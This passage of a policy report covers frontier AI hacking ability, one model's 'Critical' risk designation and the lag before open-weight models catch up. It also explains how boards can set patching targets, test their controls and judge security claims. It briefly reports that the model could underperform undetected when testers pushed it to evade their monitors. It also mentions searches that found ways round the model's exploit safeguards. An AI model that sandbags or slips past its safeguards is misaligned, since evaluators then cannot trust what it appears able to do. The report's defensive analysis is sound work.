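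The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds mostly concern models that help unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks and models that conduct whole attacks without human help. Members also agree that one test is rarely enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold. They have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help, which security practices make a target well protected, or how much evidence a decision needs. The same gaps make the Astra designation hard to check.

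### What a designation means for a company

The 1 September designation concerns what Astra can do and what OpenAI must do about it. It didn't make any company's network weaker, and it doesn't depend on whether a particular company updates its browsers, monitors its servers or keeps backups that an intruder can't reach.

It also describes the model with its cyber safeguards lowered, a version most users can't get. OpenAI tested how often Astra would complete useful security work in its standard form and in Daybreak Blue, a version of the same underlying model for approved defenders. The standard form completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, and Daybreak Blue completed 92%. On cyber red-teaming tasks, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%.

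These figures don't show how well the safeguards would withstand someone determined to get around them. OpenAI's automated searches found new ways to get help with exploit development, and OpenAI acted to block them. Four outside testing firms found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The risk from the public version is therefore probably much lower than the word "Critical" suggests, but it isn't zero.

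The High threshold may be more relevant to an ordinary company, because few companies resemble the hardest targets in Irregular's tests and many probably don't even qualify as "reasonably hardened". OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so a board that became concerned only when it heard about Astra was about seven months late in responding to the more relevant warning.

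Meta has the threshold closest to what a company wants to know, which is whether a model could take over its network. The Forum's January list describes this threshold as the automated takeover of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", such as one with every update installed and a second check on every login. Meeting it would show only that a model could take over such a network, and a company would still have to find out whether its own network fits the description.

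### Should developers judge their own models?

Developers have practical advantages in judging a model's cyber ability. They can test a model during training, long before an outsider could get it, and can spend heavily on running it without safeguards. They can act quickly, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra the day after its first conclusion. Because they control the results, they can keep dangerous details secret while software makers prepare fixes.

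OpenAI's conclusion is also more credible because a company that wanted to release Astra quickly had a reason to rate it High, and OpenAI chose Critical, which brought delay and heavier monitoring. But "our first Critical model" is a claim to be ahead of competitors, so the designation wasn't purely against OpenAI's interests.

The main objection is that the same company writes the threshold, interprets its wording, runs the tests and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision. Developers can also change the rules. OpenAI announced plans to revise its framework during the Astra case. Anthropic had already dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that a pause by one developer could let the least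 careful developers set the pace. Both changes may be sensible, but a threshold provides less assurance if the developer can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

A developer may also fail to follow its own policy. In the post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critic argues that Anthropic did not publish the discussion of Mythos Preview's risks that its policy required for a much more capable release. Anthropic now plans to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own rules. The review will not assess whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

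Self-assessment is weakest when a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI needed only a working exploit, which another expert can test, to show that Astra could break a hardened browser. A developer that says a model can't do this has to rule out poor elicitation, too small a budget and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. The developer also has the most to gain commercially from finding that a model is below the threshold, because it can then release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions.

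Anthropic argues in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) calls for developers to engage external evaluators and answer to government. But it acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing a developer's whole risk assessment, and it treats its own attempts at such a review as an experiment.

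Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. A model whose only exceptional ability was hacking would not require a review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one.

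## Turning model results into a company's readiness metrics

Even if outsiders reviewed every developer's assessment of its models, a company would still have to work out what the assessment meant for its own network. A company's readiness to prevent, detect or survive an attack depends on its exposure (what an attacker can reach), its controls (whatever stops or reveals an attacker) and its recovery (how fast it can restore systems and data). A readiness metric is a number meant to measure one or more of these.

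A model's score cannot be a company's readiness metric, because on any given day the score is the same for every company. If a manufacturer spends a year isolating its old machines and testing its backups, GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitGym will still be 42.4%.

Model results can help a company set its readiness targets. A target such as "install urgent updates within five days" depends on an assumption about what attackers can do, and a model result can show that the assumption is out of date. The company may then change the target, but it has to measure its own network to find out whether it meets the new one.

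### Four kinds of metric

Most readiness metrics measure one of four things.

| What the metric measures | Examples | What a good figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Staff trained, security tools bought | Whether any of it makes an attack harder |
| Condition | Exposed systems, unpatched flaws, share of accounts with strong login checks | Whether anyone would notice an intruder who got in anyway |
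| Performance | Time to patch, detect, contain and restore | Whether the times would hold in a worse incident |
| Tested outcome | Whether authorised attackers reached their goal | Whether other attackers would do better |

Activity metrics, such as hours of security training, are the easiest to count, and model results rarely give a company reason to change its targets for them. For example, a higher pass rate on AISI's expert tasks is no reason to think that employees need ten hours of training instead of five. AISI's cloud exercise is an exception, because it found critical flaws so cheaply that a company has good reason to run such tests every few months instead of once a year.

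Model findings affect exposure more than any other condition metric. Astra found a flaw in a fully updated database system, so a company that tolerates a few databases open to the internet has reason to set that target at zero. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, argues similarly in the Risky Business podcast *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that patching faster will get organisations only so far, and that they will also have to expose less to the internet. Astra's skill at reverse engineering doesn't change the target for how many accounts should have a second login check, which was already all of them.

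Counts of unpatched flaws are harder to use. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that more than 40,000 flaws were added to the public catalogue in 2025, while CISA listed about 400 as newly exploited. About 40 of those were zero-days. Since the exploited flaws were roughly 1% of the total, a company could fix 99% of flaws and still leave open every one that attackers were using. Models may raise that proportion. Astra built working exploits for 42% of the known flaws in ExploitGym, so ignoring a flaw because nobody has exploited it yet is less safe than it was. But the flaws in ExploitGym aren't a random sample, so nobody can use that percentage to predict how many of the 40,000 will become dangerous.

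Time to patch is the performance metric with the most direct evidence. Browser makers often publish a fix in their source code some time before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. This is a reason to install browser updates as soon as they arrive. However, a company that measures patching time from the update's arrival leaves out the earlier period when the fix was public and its staff were already vulnerable.

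The most relevant result for setting a time-to-detect target is GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy, which took little more than five hours. A company that aims to notice intruders within a day would be too slow for an attack at that pace, though the run doesn't show how long an attack on that company would take. Published model results are little help in setting a time-to-restore target, because it depends on how long the business can survive without its systems, which is the same whether a person or an AI agent shut them down.

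Tested outcomes come closest to measuring readiness as a whole. Companies can use findings about models to decide what an exercise includes, for example by giving the authorised attackers AI agents or starting them from a supplier's software, but not to predict its result. Exercises should also record more than one measure. The faster organisation in CISA's exercise would have looked excellent on response times alone, although the attackers still reached its most sensitive systems.

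Companies run few such exercises, so the results have the same small-sample uncertainty as a model's ten runs on a range. If authorised attackers fail in all three attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for their true success rate still extends to 71%.

### The open-weight lag

A company also needs to know when a new ability will reach ordinary attackers. It can estimate this roughly from the lag between closed and open-weight models. AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. On single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released about seven months earlier.

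Other researchers have measured the lag in different ways. Lyptus Research compared time horizons (reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*), and Epoch AI used an index of cyber ability (reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the most recent comparison, used three new ranges with stronger security measures.

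| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Time horizons | about 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 | about 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

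AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and the estimates agree closely enough to use it that way, but they come from only a handful of models. In AISI's July study, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then. The upper estimate of seven months therefore applies only to the stronger of the two open-weight models.

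The true lag may also be somewhat shorter than AISI's figures. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also ran them through outside providers. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post about AI ability in general, says such providers may run a model less well than its developer would, which would make the gap look larger. The post also suggests that public benchmarks make the gap look almost half its real size, but AISI's tasks are private.

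A bigger problem is that the lag differs by skill. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but had no verified solutions on FrontierCyber, where models search real software for flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, solved 15% of the challenges in Irregular's later assessment, possibly on a different snapshot. A company might therefore have longer to prepare for attackers who discover their own zero-days than for attackers who turn published fixes into exploits. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that companies have no time left to prepare for the second group.

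Jumps in ability also made the estimate of the lag less certain. In July, AISI said it could not predict from the estimate whether open-weight models would reproduce the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December an open-weight model had matched Claude Mythos 5, which was newer than either, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. Neither the open-weight model nor Claude Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, so the result doesn't show how soon an open-weight model will match the two Astra models that did. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match them between January and April 2027, counting from Astra's release in September 2026.

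The window also depends on safeguards keeping attackers away from closed models in the meantime, which they do only partly. The NCSC has seen attackers use access bought from illegal resellers. A developer of open-weight models can try to lengthen the window by weakening a model before releasing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber ability, but AISI found the model comparable to Mythos 5. The curbs may have weakened it, but they did not keep it behind the closed models of June.

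Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, is more pessimistic. It says the assumption that attackers will trail the best models by many months "is no longer safe", according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. One of its reasons is that researchers have reproduced many of Claude Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because confirming a flaw is easier once someone has found it. Even so, a prudent company would plan for a lag of four months and not count on a longer one.

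### Patching time and the window

Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 January that can turn any published fix into a working exploit within a day. A logistics company takes 45 days to install updates on its internet-facing systems. Its managers read that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, and conclude that they are safe because 45 days is much less than four months.

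The lag before an open-weight model gives attackers a new ability occurs once, while a company's 45-day patching time starts again with every new flaw, so the two can't be compared directly. After the lag ends, attackers can have an exploit one day after each fix appears, leaving the company vulnerable for another 44 days. Ten such flaws a year would add up to 440 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately. Patching in five days would reduce the total to 40.

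The managers should instead compare the lag with the time they need to change how they patch. Say they can shorten patching time by eight days a month, starting on 1 February, once they have a budget. Patching time would fall from 45 days to five by 1 July, six months after the closed model's release.

| If the open-weight model arrives after | The company's patching time will be |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 21 days |
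| 5 months | 13 days |
| 7 months | 5 days, reached a month early |

The month they spent waiting for a budget matters a lot. If they had started on 1 January, they would have been down to 13 days after four months and finished after five.

Improvements of this size do happen, but not for every kind of flaw. A UK government service scans public bodies' internet-facing systems and tells them what to fix. According to longform.social, which cites government figures from February 2026, the time to fix weaknesses in DNS (which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use) fell from 50 days to 8. For other flaws, it fell from 53 days to 32.

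A company probably can't clear its whole backlog within the window either. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* cites research showing that organisations of all sizes fix only about 10% of their open flaws a month. At that rate, about 66% of today's flaws would still be open after four months and 48% after seven (0.9⁴ and 0.9⁷), not counting new ones. Tenable has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, but such a low rate is still a reason to choose carefully.

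### What official guidance asks for

Governments have mostly responded to AI by tightening targets for familiar metrics. On 1 May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers long-unnoticed flaws. The agency advised them to start with internet-facing systems and automate updates where they can, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. SQ Magazine notes that the NCSC also reissued its vulnerability management guidance that day.

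The 2024 edition of that guidance allowed five days to install updates on internet-facing services, a week for operating systems and applications (The Stack, *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*), and up to 14 days for internal or isolated systems (Qualys, *Key Insights from the NCSC's Vulnerability Management Guidance*, 2024). After Astra's results on Zero Energy, the NCSC advised companies to install updates within hours. This is the clearest case so far of a model result changing a readiness target.

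The US rules are more detailed. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and leave lesser ones for later. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the four questions that decide the deadline:

- Can outsiders reach the system?
- Does CISA list the flaw as one that attackers have exploited?
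- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

Federal civilian agencies' patching deadlines range from three to 60 days, and some minor flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) explains that the three-day deadline applies when the flaw has been exploited, attacks on it can be automated, the system is exposed, and the attacker would gain full control. In some cases, the agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, which a record of patching times would not show.

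Model results matter most for the question about automation. If a published test shows that a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw without help, the answer for that kind may change from no to yes, and the deadline may become shorter. The agency must establish for itself whether outsiders can reach the system, and must confirm its list of exposed addresses every quarter. The directive binds only federal agencies, which had 180 days to comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for adopting matching rules. Private companies that buy the same cloud services may also benefit.

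In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint statement asking business leaders to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported technology, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. They give no numerical targets, but they say that having controls is not enough and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident. Only test results can justify much confidence in that. *Frontier AI* (2026), written by New Zealand's NCSC for technical staff, similarly asks organisations to review whether they can detect and contain malicious activity.

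The 2024 version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework groups the outcomes a company should aim for under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company describes its current state and the state it wants to reach, and chooses its own measurements and targets. The framework is therefore little help in deciding whether five days is fast enough, but it is more useful for finding what a company has failed to measure. A company that reports only patching times, exposed systems and login checks has covered parts of "identify" and "protect", but has no figure for how well it would detect an intruder, respond or recover.

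### Monetary risk models

Directors often want risk expressed in money. The best-known method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), estimates how often a company will suffer a loss and how large each loss will be, and in its simplest form multiplies the two. In practice, analysts enter a range for each quantity and simulate thousands of possible years to estimate how likely the company is to lose more than a given amount.

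A hypothetical company faces 20 serious attempts a year, of which 2% succeed, and it loses an average of £3 million each time one does. Its expected loss is £1.2 million a year. If the true success rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, the expected loss could be anywhere from £0.6 million to £3 million. An analyst who replaced the 2% with a model's 60% completion rate on an undefended range would get £36 million, but that rate was measured on a different network from the company's.

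A company's own experience is a poor check on such a model. A company with a 5% chance of a major breach each year has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. At 10% a year, the chance is still 35%. Ten years without a major breach are only weak evidence that the lower figure is right, and attackers' tools will have changed over that time. Insurers can pool claims from many companies, but AI-run attacks are too recent for insurers to have long records of them.

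The consultants who build these models may also sell the protections that the models recommend, and small changes to the inputs can produce almost any answer. The models are more trustworthy for comparing options than for predicting losses. In the example, suppose that isolating the databases would halve the share of attacks that succeed, saving between £0.3 million and £1.5 million a year. If it cost £0.2 million a year, it would be worth doing under any of the assumptions, so the directors could approve it without relying on the £1.2 million estimate.

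### Vendors' scores

Some security vendors combine their findings into a single score for a company. Cyber Tzar, for example, runs automated penetration tests and risk assessments and produces a score out of 1,000, "just like a credit score". This score does describe the company, whereas Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index ranks AI models.

Lenders can check credit scores against repayment records for millions of loans. To validate a cyber score in the same way, a vendor would have to record companies' scores in advance and show that those with low scores later suffered more breaches. If the score claims to measure readiness for AI attacks, those breaches would have to include enough attacks by AI agents, and the NCSC saw a marked rise in such attacks only from September 2026. Until a vendor publishes such a comparison, its score is an opinion, possibly a well-informed one, about which weaknesses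 matter most.

Commercial interest also affects which inputs a vendor chooses. Tenable says in its commentary on the CISA directive that organisations that have invested in continuous discovery of their systems and in "exposure management" are well placed to comply. This is probably true, but Tenable sells these kinds of product. A company that scored itself on such purchases would be measuring activity rather than readiness.

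### Numbers that hide an open door

Even a well-chosen metric becomes less reliable once people's bonuses depend on it. Average time to patch, for example, usually counts only the flaws that staff have fixed. Suppose a company updates 95 of its 100 servers on day three and leaves the other five unpatched because they run old software. Its average is three days. If an engineer then spends months on the five old servers and fixes them on day 200, the average rises to nearly 13 days. The metric gets worse even though the company is safer, so a manager who cares mainly about the metric will leave the old servers alone. Reporting the number of unfixed flaws and the age of the oldest one removes most of that incentive.

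A coverage percentage can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. A company that protects 99% of its 3,000 accounts with a second login check leaves 30 unprotected. If each of those has an independent 5% chance that its password has leaked, there is a 79% chance that at least one is open to an attacker (1 − 0.95³⁰). At 99.9% coverage, three accounts are unprotected and the chance is 14%. The two percentages look almost identical to directors. The difference matters more when an attacker has agents that can try every account with little effort, so the number of unprotected accounts and what those accounts can access are more useful to report than the percentage.

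### Patching so fast that it causes outages

Faster patching is also risky, because an update can break the system it is meant to protect. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), and many people wondered whether AI was to blame. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

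Only the NSA's outage has a stated link to hurried patching. In October, AI helped find widespread flaws in PHP, a language that runs many of the world's websites, and authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up after the patching. The agency said that its network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether haste was the problem. Grantham-Philips and colleagues add that the PHP work caused limited outages elsewhere.

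The other cases fit less well. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying over the summer, so that fix was hardly rushed out in a few days. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and Apple had an internal update that went wrong. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, points to decades of underinvestment and technical debt, meaning old code that organisations have put off repairing. That would also make urgent patches riskier, because fragile systems are more likely to fail when someone changes them. Former security officials told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. The risk is real, but the November outages are weak evidence of how often urgent patches cause outages.

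How long a company should test an update before installing it depends on the system. In another hypothetical, an exposed server has a 0.1% chance per day of being breached through an unpatched flaw, and a breach would cost £5 million. Each day of delay therefore costs £5,000 on average. Three days of testing would cut the chance of a £1 million outage from 2% to 0.5%, which saves £15,000 on average, the same as the cost of the delay. If AI doubles the daily chance of a breach, the delay costs £30,000, and the company should install the update sooner. On an internal server with a tenth of the original risk, the delay costs £1,500, and the company should test first.

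Companies can avoid part of this trade-off by updating a few machines first and the rest once those have run without trouble. The NCSC recommends this as a way to test updates without delaying them. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* notes that the NCSC also makes exceptions to its rule of updating by default for safety-critical systems. A company that reports its patching time could also report how many updates failed and how many hours of downtime they caused, because a team could otherwise meet a three-day target by skipping the tests.

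## What evidence boards and audit committees should ask for

Directors learn about a company's security mainly from the managers who run it, and those managers also have to win budgets and explain mistakes. A team that skips its tests to meet a patching target, for example, is unlikely to tell the board. Even an honest manager can misjudge a control that nobody has tried to break. The board therefore has to decide which claims to accept and which to pay someone else to check.

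### Who does what

Management runs the company's defences. The chief information security officer (CISO) chooses tools, sets patching times and reports the results. The board of directors decides how much risk the company will accept, approves the largest budgets and supervises the managers. The audit committee is a small group of directors, mostly or entirely from outside management, that oversees the accounts and the auditors. Many boards also have it oversee cyber risk. Internal auditors are employees who examine other departments' work and report to the audit committee. Outside assessors, such as accounting firms and penetration testers, work under contract.

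Suppose the CISO tells the board that the company can restore its ordering system within eight hours. Management holds the evidence for this claim. Internal audit can attend a restoration exercise and time it, and outside testers can test whether an intruder could destroy the backups first. The audit committee decides whether the claim matters enough to pay for either check, and the board decides whether eight hours is fast enough. The directors would find it harder to judge the backup system if they had designed it themselves.

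### Assurance and independence

Assurance means grounds for confidence in a claim, supplied by someone able to check it. In a formal assurance engagement, a professional gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and gives a conclusion that other people can rely on. ISAE 3000, the international standard for most such work outside the audit of accounts, distinguishes two levels, neither of which is a guarantee. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives a positive opinion, such as that the controls worked throughout the year. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the controls had failed.

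Closing the accounts of people who leave the company is a simple control that illustrates the difference. For limited assurance, an assessor might ask how the process works and read the monthly summaries. For reasonable assurance, the assessor might also pick 60 leavers from the payroll records and check when each account closed. If 30 of the year's 1,000 leavers still had working accounts, the interviews and summaries might never reveal it, but a random sample of 60 would have about an 85% chance of including at least one of them.

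The criteria an assessor uses matter as much as the level of assurance. An assessor can give reasonable assurance that a company closed accounts on time and reviewed its alerts every day without giving an opinion on whether those controls would stop an AI agent. A penetration test usually isn't an assurance engagement. The testers report what they found within an agreed scope and give no opinion on the rest.

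An independent assessor has no interest in the result that could distort their judgement, or lead a sensible outsider to suspect that it had. A consultancy that installs a monitoring system and then assesses it is reviewing its own work. Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries, but they can be independent of the IT department if the audit committee protects their jobs and budget. The assessor also needs technical skill, because an accountant with no stake in the result may not notice that a test used a model that refuses to attack.

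### Legal and professional duties

Five sets of rules cover much of what boards and auditors must do about cyber risk in the US, the EU and the UK.

| Rules | Who follows them | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC cyber disclosure rules | Companies with shares listed in the US | Report serious incidents and describe how the board oversees cyber risk | December 2023 |
| NIS2 Directive | Medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport in the EU | The management body approves security measures, oversees them and takes training | October 2024 deadline for national laws |
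| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | The management body takes ultimate responsibility, and selected firms undergo threat-led penetration tests | January 2025 |
| UK Cyber Governance Code of Practice | Medium and large organisations, voluntarily | Directors obtain at least quarterly reports and ensure at least yearly incident exercises | April 2025 |
| Institute of Internal Auditors' Cybersecurity Topical Requirement | Internal auditors who work to the institute's standards | Assess governance, risk management and controls whenever an audit covers cybersecurity | February 2026 |

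The American disclosure rules require a company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, and to describe its risk management, strategy and governance each year, according to Weil's *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin*. Under Item 106, the annual description must include how the board learns about cyber risks and whether the company uses outside assessors, but not what the assessors found. A company with weak oversight could comply by describing it accurately.

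These rules may change. Gharia (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* that five banking and securities associations asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in April to rescind both the incident rule and Item 106, or at least to narrow them and protect companies that make forward-looking statements. Their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), asks for the same relief for foreign companies, which have parallel duties. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Paul Atkins announced a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K, which contains Item 106. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying that item, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

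Companies were still reporting under the incident rule in summer 2026. River Financial Corp filed a report on 25 June and then amended it three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a seller of filing data. The guide also describes how Upbound Group disclosed incidents voluntarily because it did not consider them material. A board that counts only its competitors' mandatory reports will therefore underestimate how often those competitors have incidents.

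NIS2 is closer to a duty to manage security well. An organisation's management body can be held liable if the organisation breaks the security requirements, which include having procedures to assess whether its security measures work. But NIS2 is a directive, so it applies to companies through national law, and many countries missed the 2024 deadline for passing those laws. A company with offices in several EU countries has to check the law in each.

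The most demanding test is DORA's threat-led penetration testing, in which skilled testers imitate real attackers against a financial firm's live systems without the firm's ordinary defenders knowing. Supervisors choose which firms must do this, and those firms are normally tested at least every three years. Supervisors then confirm that the firm carried out the test properly, which it can do even if the testers got in.

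None of the five sets of rules names AI-enabled attacks in its requirements. The SEC warned that AI could make cyber threats worse in the explanation published with its 2023 rules, and NIS2's introductory text mentions AI as a tool for defenders. The general wording of the requirements still covers such attacks. DORA requires firms to follow technological developments that affect their security. Under the UK Code, boards should make sure that risk assessments reflect changes in technology and threats, and the internal auditors' requirement covers how a company monitors emerging threats. Criminals now use AI agents, so a threat-led test that ignored these agents would also be a poor imitation of real attackers.

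The legal minimum for an individual director can be much lower. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors breach their duty of oversight only if they act in bad faith, for example by setting up no reporting system or knowingly ignoring warnings. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major intrusion, although shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cyber risk for about two years. Directors can meet that standard and still know little about whether their company's defences work.

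### What directors think of their own oversight

Most directors believe they oversee AI adoption and cyber risk well. *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* (Geller, 2026) describes a survey of more than 200 directors of US companies, which the advisory firm BDO conducted in June 2026 and published on 19 October. Eighty per cent said a clear governance framework guided their board's oversight of both areas. Nearly half thought board members need cybersecurity expertise. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that directors expected their most significant challenge to be keeping pace with AI and other new technology.

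If the 200 directors were a random sample, the 80% figure would have a margin of error of five to six points. The question itself is a bigger limitation, because a governance framework settles who is responsible and when reports arrive, but the reports can still be wrong. The question also combines a company's own use of AI with its protection against attacks, so a director who was confident about only one of them could not answer accurately.

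Surveys that asked other questions had less favourable results. *APAC boards lag on AI & cyber oversight, report says* (Sugue, 2026) reports that only 15% of governance leaders in Asia-Pacific were very confident that their board had the information, expertise and processes to oversee significant risks. This is compatible with BDO's 80%, because "very confident" is a stricter test, the respondents included executives and company lawyers, and most of their organisations were Australian. Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that 82% of directors rated CISOs' reporting on regulatory trends as satisfactory or better, but only 47% said the same of how CISOs explained the impact of evolving threats.

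In a June survey of 132 public-company directors, 65% put AI among their board's top issues for the next quarter, up from 27% in early 2025, and a record 43% chose cyber threats. Sikora (2026), in *NACD Quarterly Survey*, attributes part of the rise to the launch of Claude Mythos. Directors will therefore be interested in a manager's claim about such a model, but many may not know how to check it.

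### "Our controls would stop an attack by a model of this level"

This claim is reassuring, and it depends on at least five premises.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Who can supply it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability that the claim assumes | Results that state the version, safeguards, tools and budget | The developer or an independent evaluator | Much better results with a larger budget or better tools |
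| The test resembled the company's systems | A written comparison, including starting access and defenders | Security staff, with a check by internal audit or outside testers | An important route into the company that the test left out |
| The company's controls stop comparable attacks | Authorised attacks by agents of similar ability | Outside testers | A run that reaches its objective |
| The results are still current | Dates of the tests and a list of changes since | Security staff and internal audit | A stronger model that attackers can use, or a major change to the network |
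| The remaining loss is acceptable | A costed worst case and a timed restoration exercise | Finance and operations managers, with the board as judge | A restoration that takes longer than the business can survive |

A board can start by asking what "this level" means. A model has no single level, because its results depend on the skill tested and how much the tester spent. The CISO should be able to name the model, the test and the conditions, or point to a report that discloses enough to judge whether the result is valid. Someone then has to compare the test with the company's own network, because success or failure on one network doesn't automatically transfer to another.

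The third premise is the most likely to lack evidence. A company may know that its software blocks a set of known malicious files, but an AI agent might never use one. It might instead log in with a stolen password, read the company wiki and try twenty attack routes overnight. A comparable test has to include such behaviour, and the defenders should not know when to expect it.

The testers also need the right version of the model. The standard version of GPT-6 Astra completes few red-teaming tasks, whereas the version for approved defenders completes most. If a testing firm used the standard version and reported that Astra failed to get in, the failure might be due to OpenAI's refusals rather than the company's controls. Switching to an open-weight model would avoid some refusals, but might make the attacker weaker than the claim assumes.

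Even a good test gives limited support to a claim about what an agent "would" do. If an agent fails in all 35 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends to 10%. The computing for 35 runs would cost about $15,000 at $429 a run, the median cost of GPT-6 Astra's successes on Zero Energy. That is cheap enough to make repeated tests practical, which they rarely are with human experts. But the interval applies only to that agent under those conditions, and a single successful run would disprove a claim that the agent would fail.

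A CISO could make a narrower claim that the evidence supports much better, such as "In 35 runs in October, agents with an ordinary employee's login never reached the customer database, and our staff cut off 31 of them within an hour." The directors would then know what the testers tried and could ask about the four that staff did not cut off within an hour.

Results also go out of date. Under DORA's normal schedule, a bank that finished a threat-led test in March 2025 might not need another until March 2028. In the first of those three years, the best models went from completing none of AISI's expert tasks to completing most of them. Supervisors can demand more frequent tests, but a board would do better to set its own triggers for retesting, such as a new model that clearly outperforms the one in the last test, a merger or a move to a new cloud provider. Testing against the best available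 closed model also keeps the results useful for somewhat longer, because open-weight models take some months to match it.

The last premise, that the company could survive a successful attack, has to come from the board. Testing a model can't establish it, because it depends on the company's backups, cash and customers. Directors need to know this even if the controls stop most attacks. Suppose the controls stop 95% of serious attacks and the company faces 20 a year. If the attacks are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds within the year (1 − 0.95²⁰).

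### "This model could breach us, so we need this budget"

The first half of this claim is fairly easy to support. "Could" requires only one workable route, and AISI's staff found a critical one in their own platform for less than £150 in tokens. A board that debates whether a breach is possible is probably wasting time. The word "so" is harder to justify, because a model's score can't show that a particular purchase would help.

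Directors are often unsure about this step. *Seven in 10 boards now build cyber into enterprise risk* (Recamara, 2026) reports a survey by the insurance broker Willis, in which 70% of organisations include cyber in board-level risk but only 46% feel their board understands whether security spending works. The premises of the budget claim are similar to those of the first claim, but the third and fifth must also cover the purchase.

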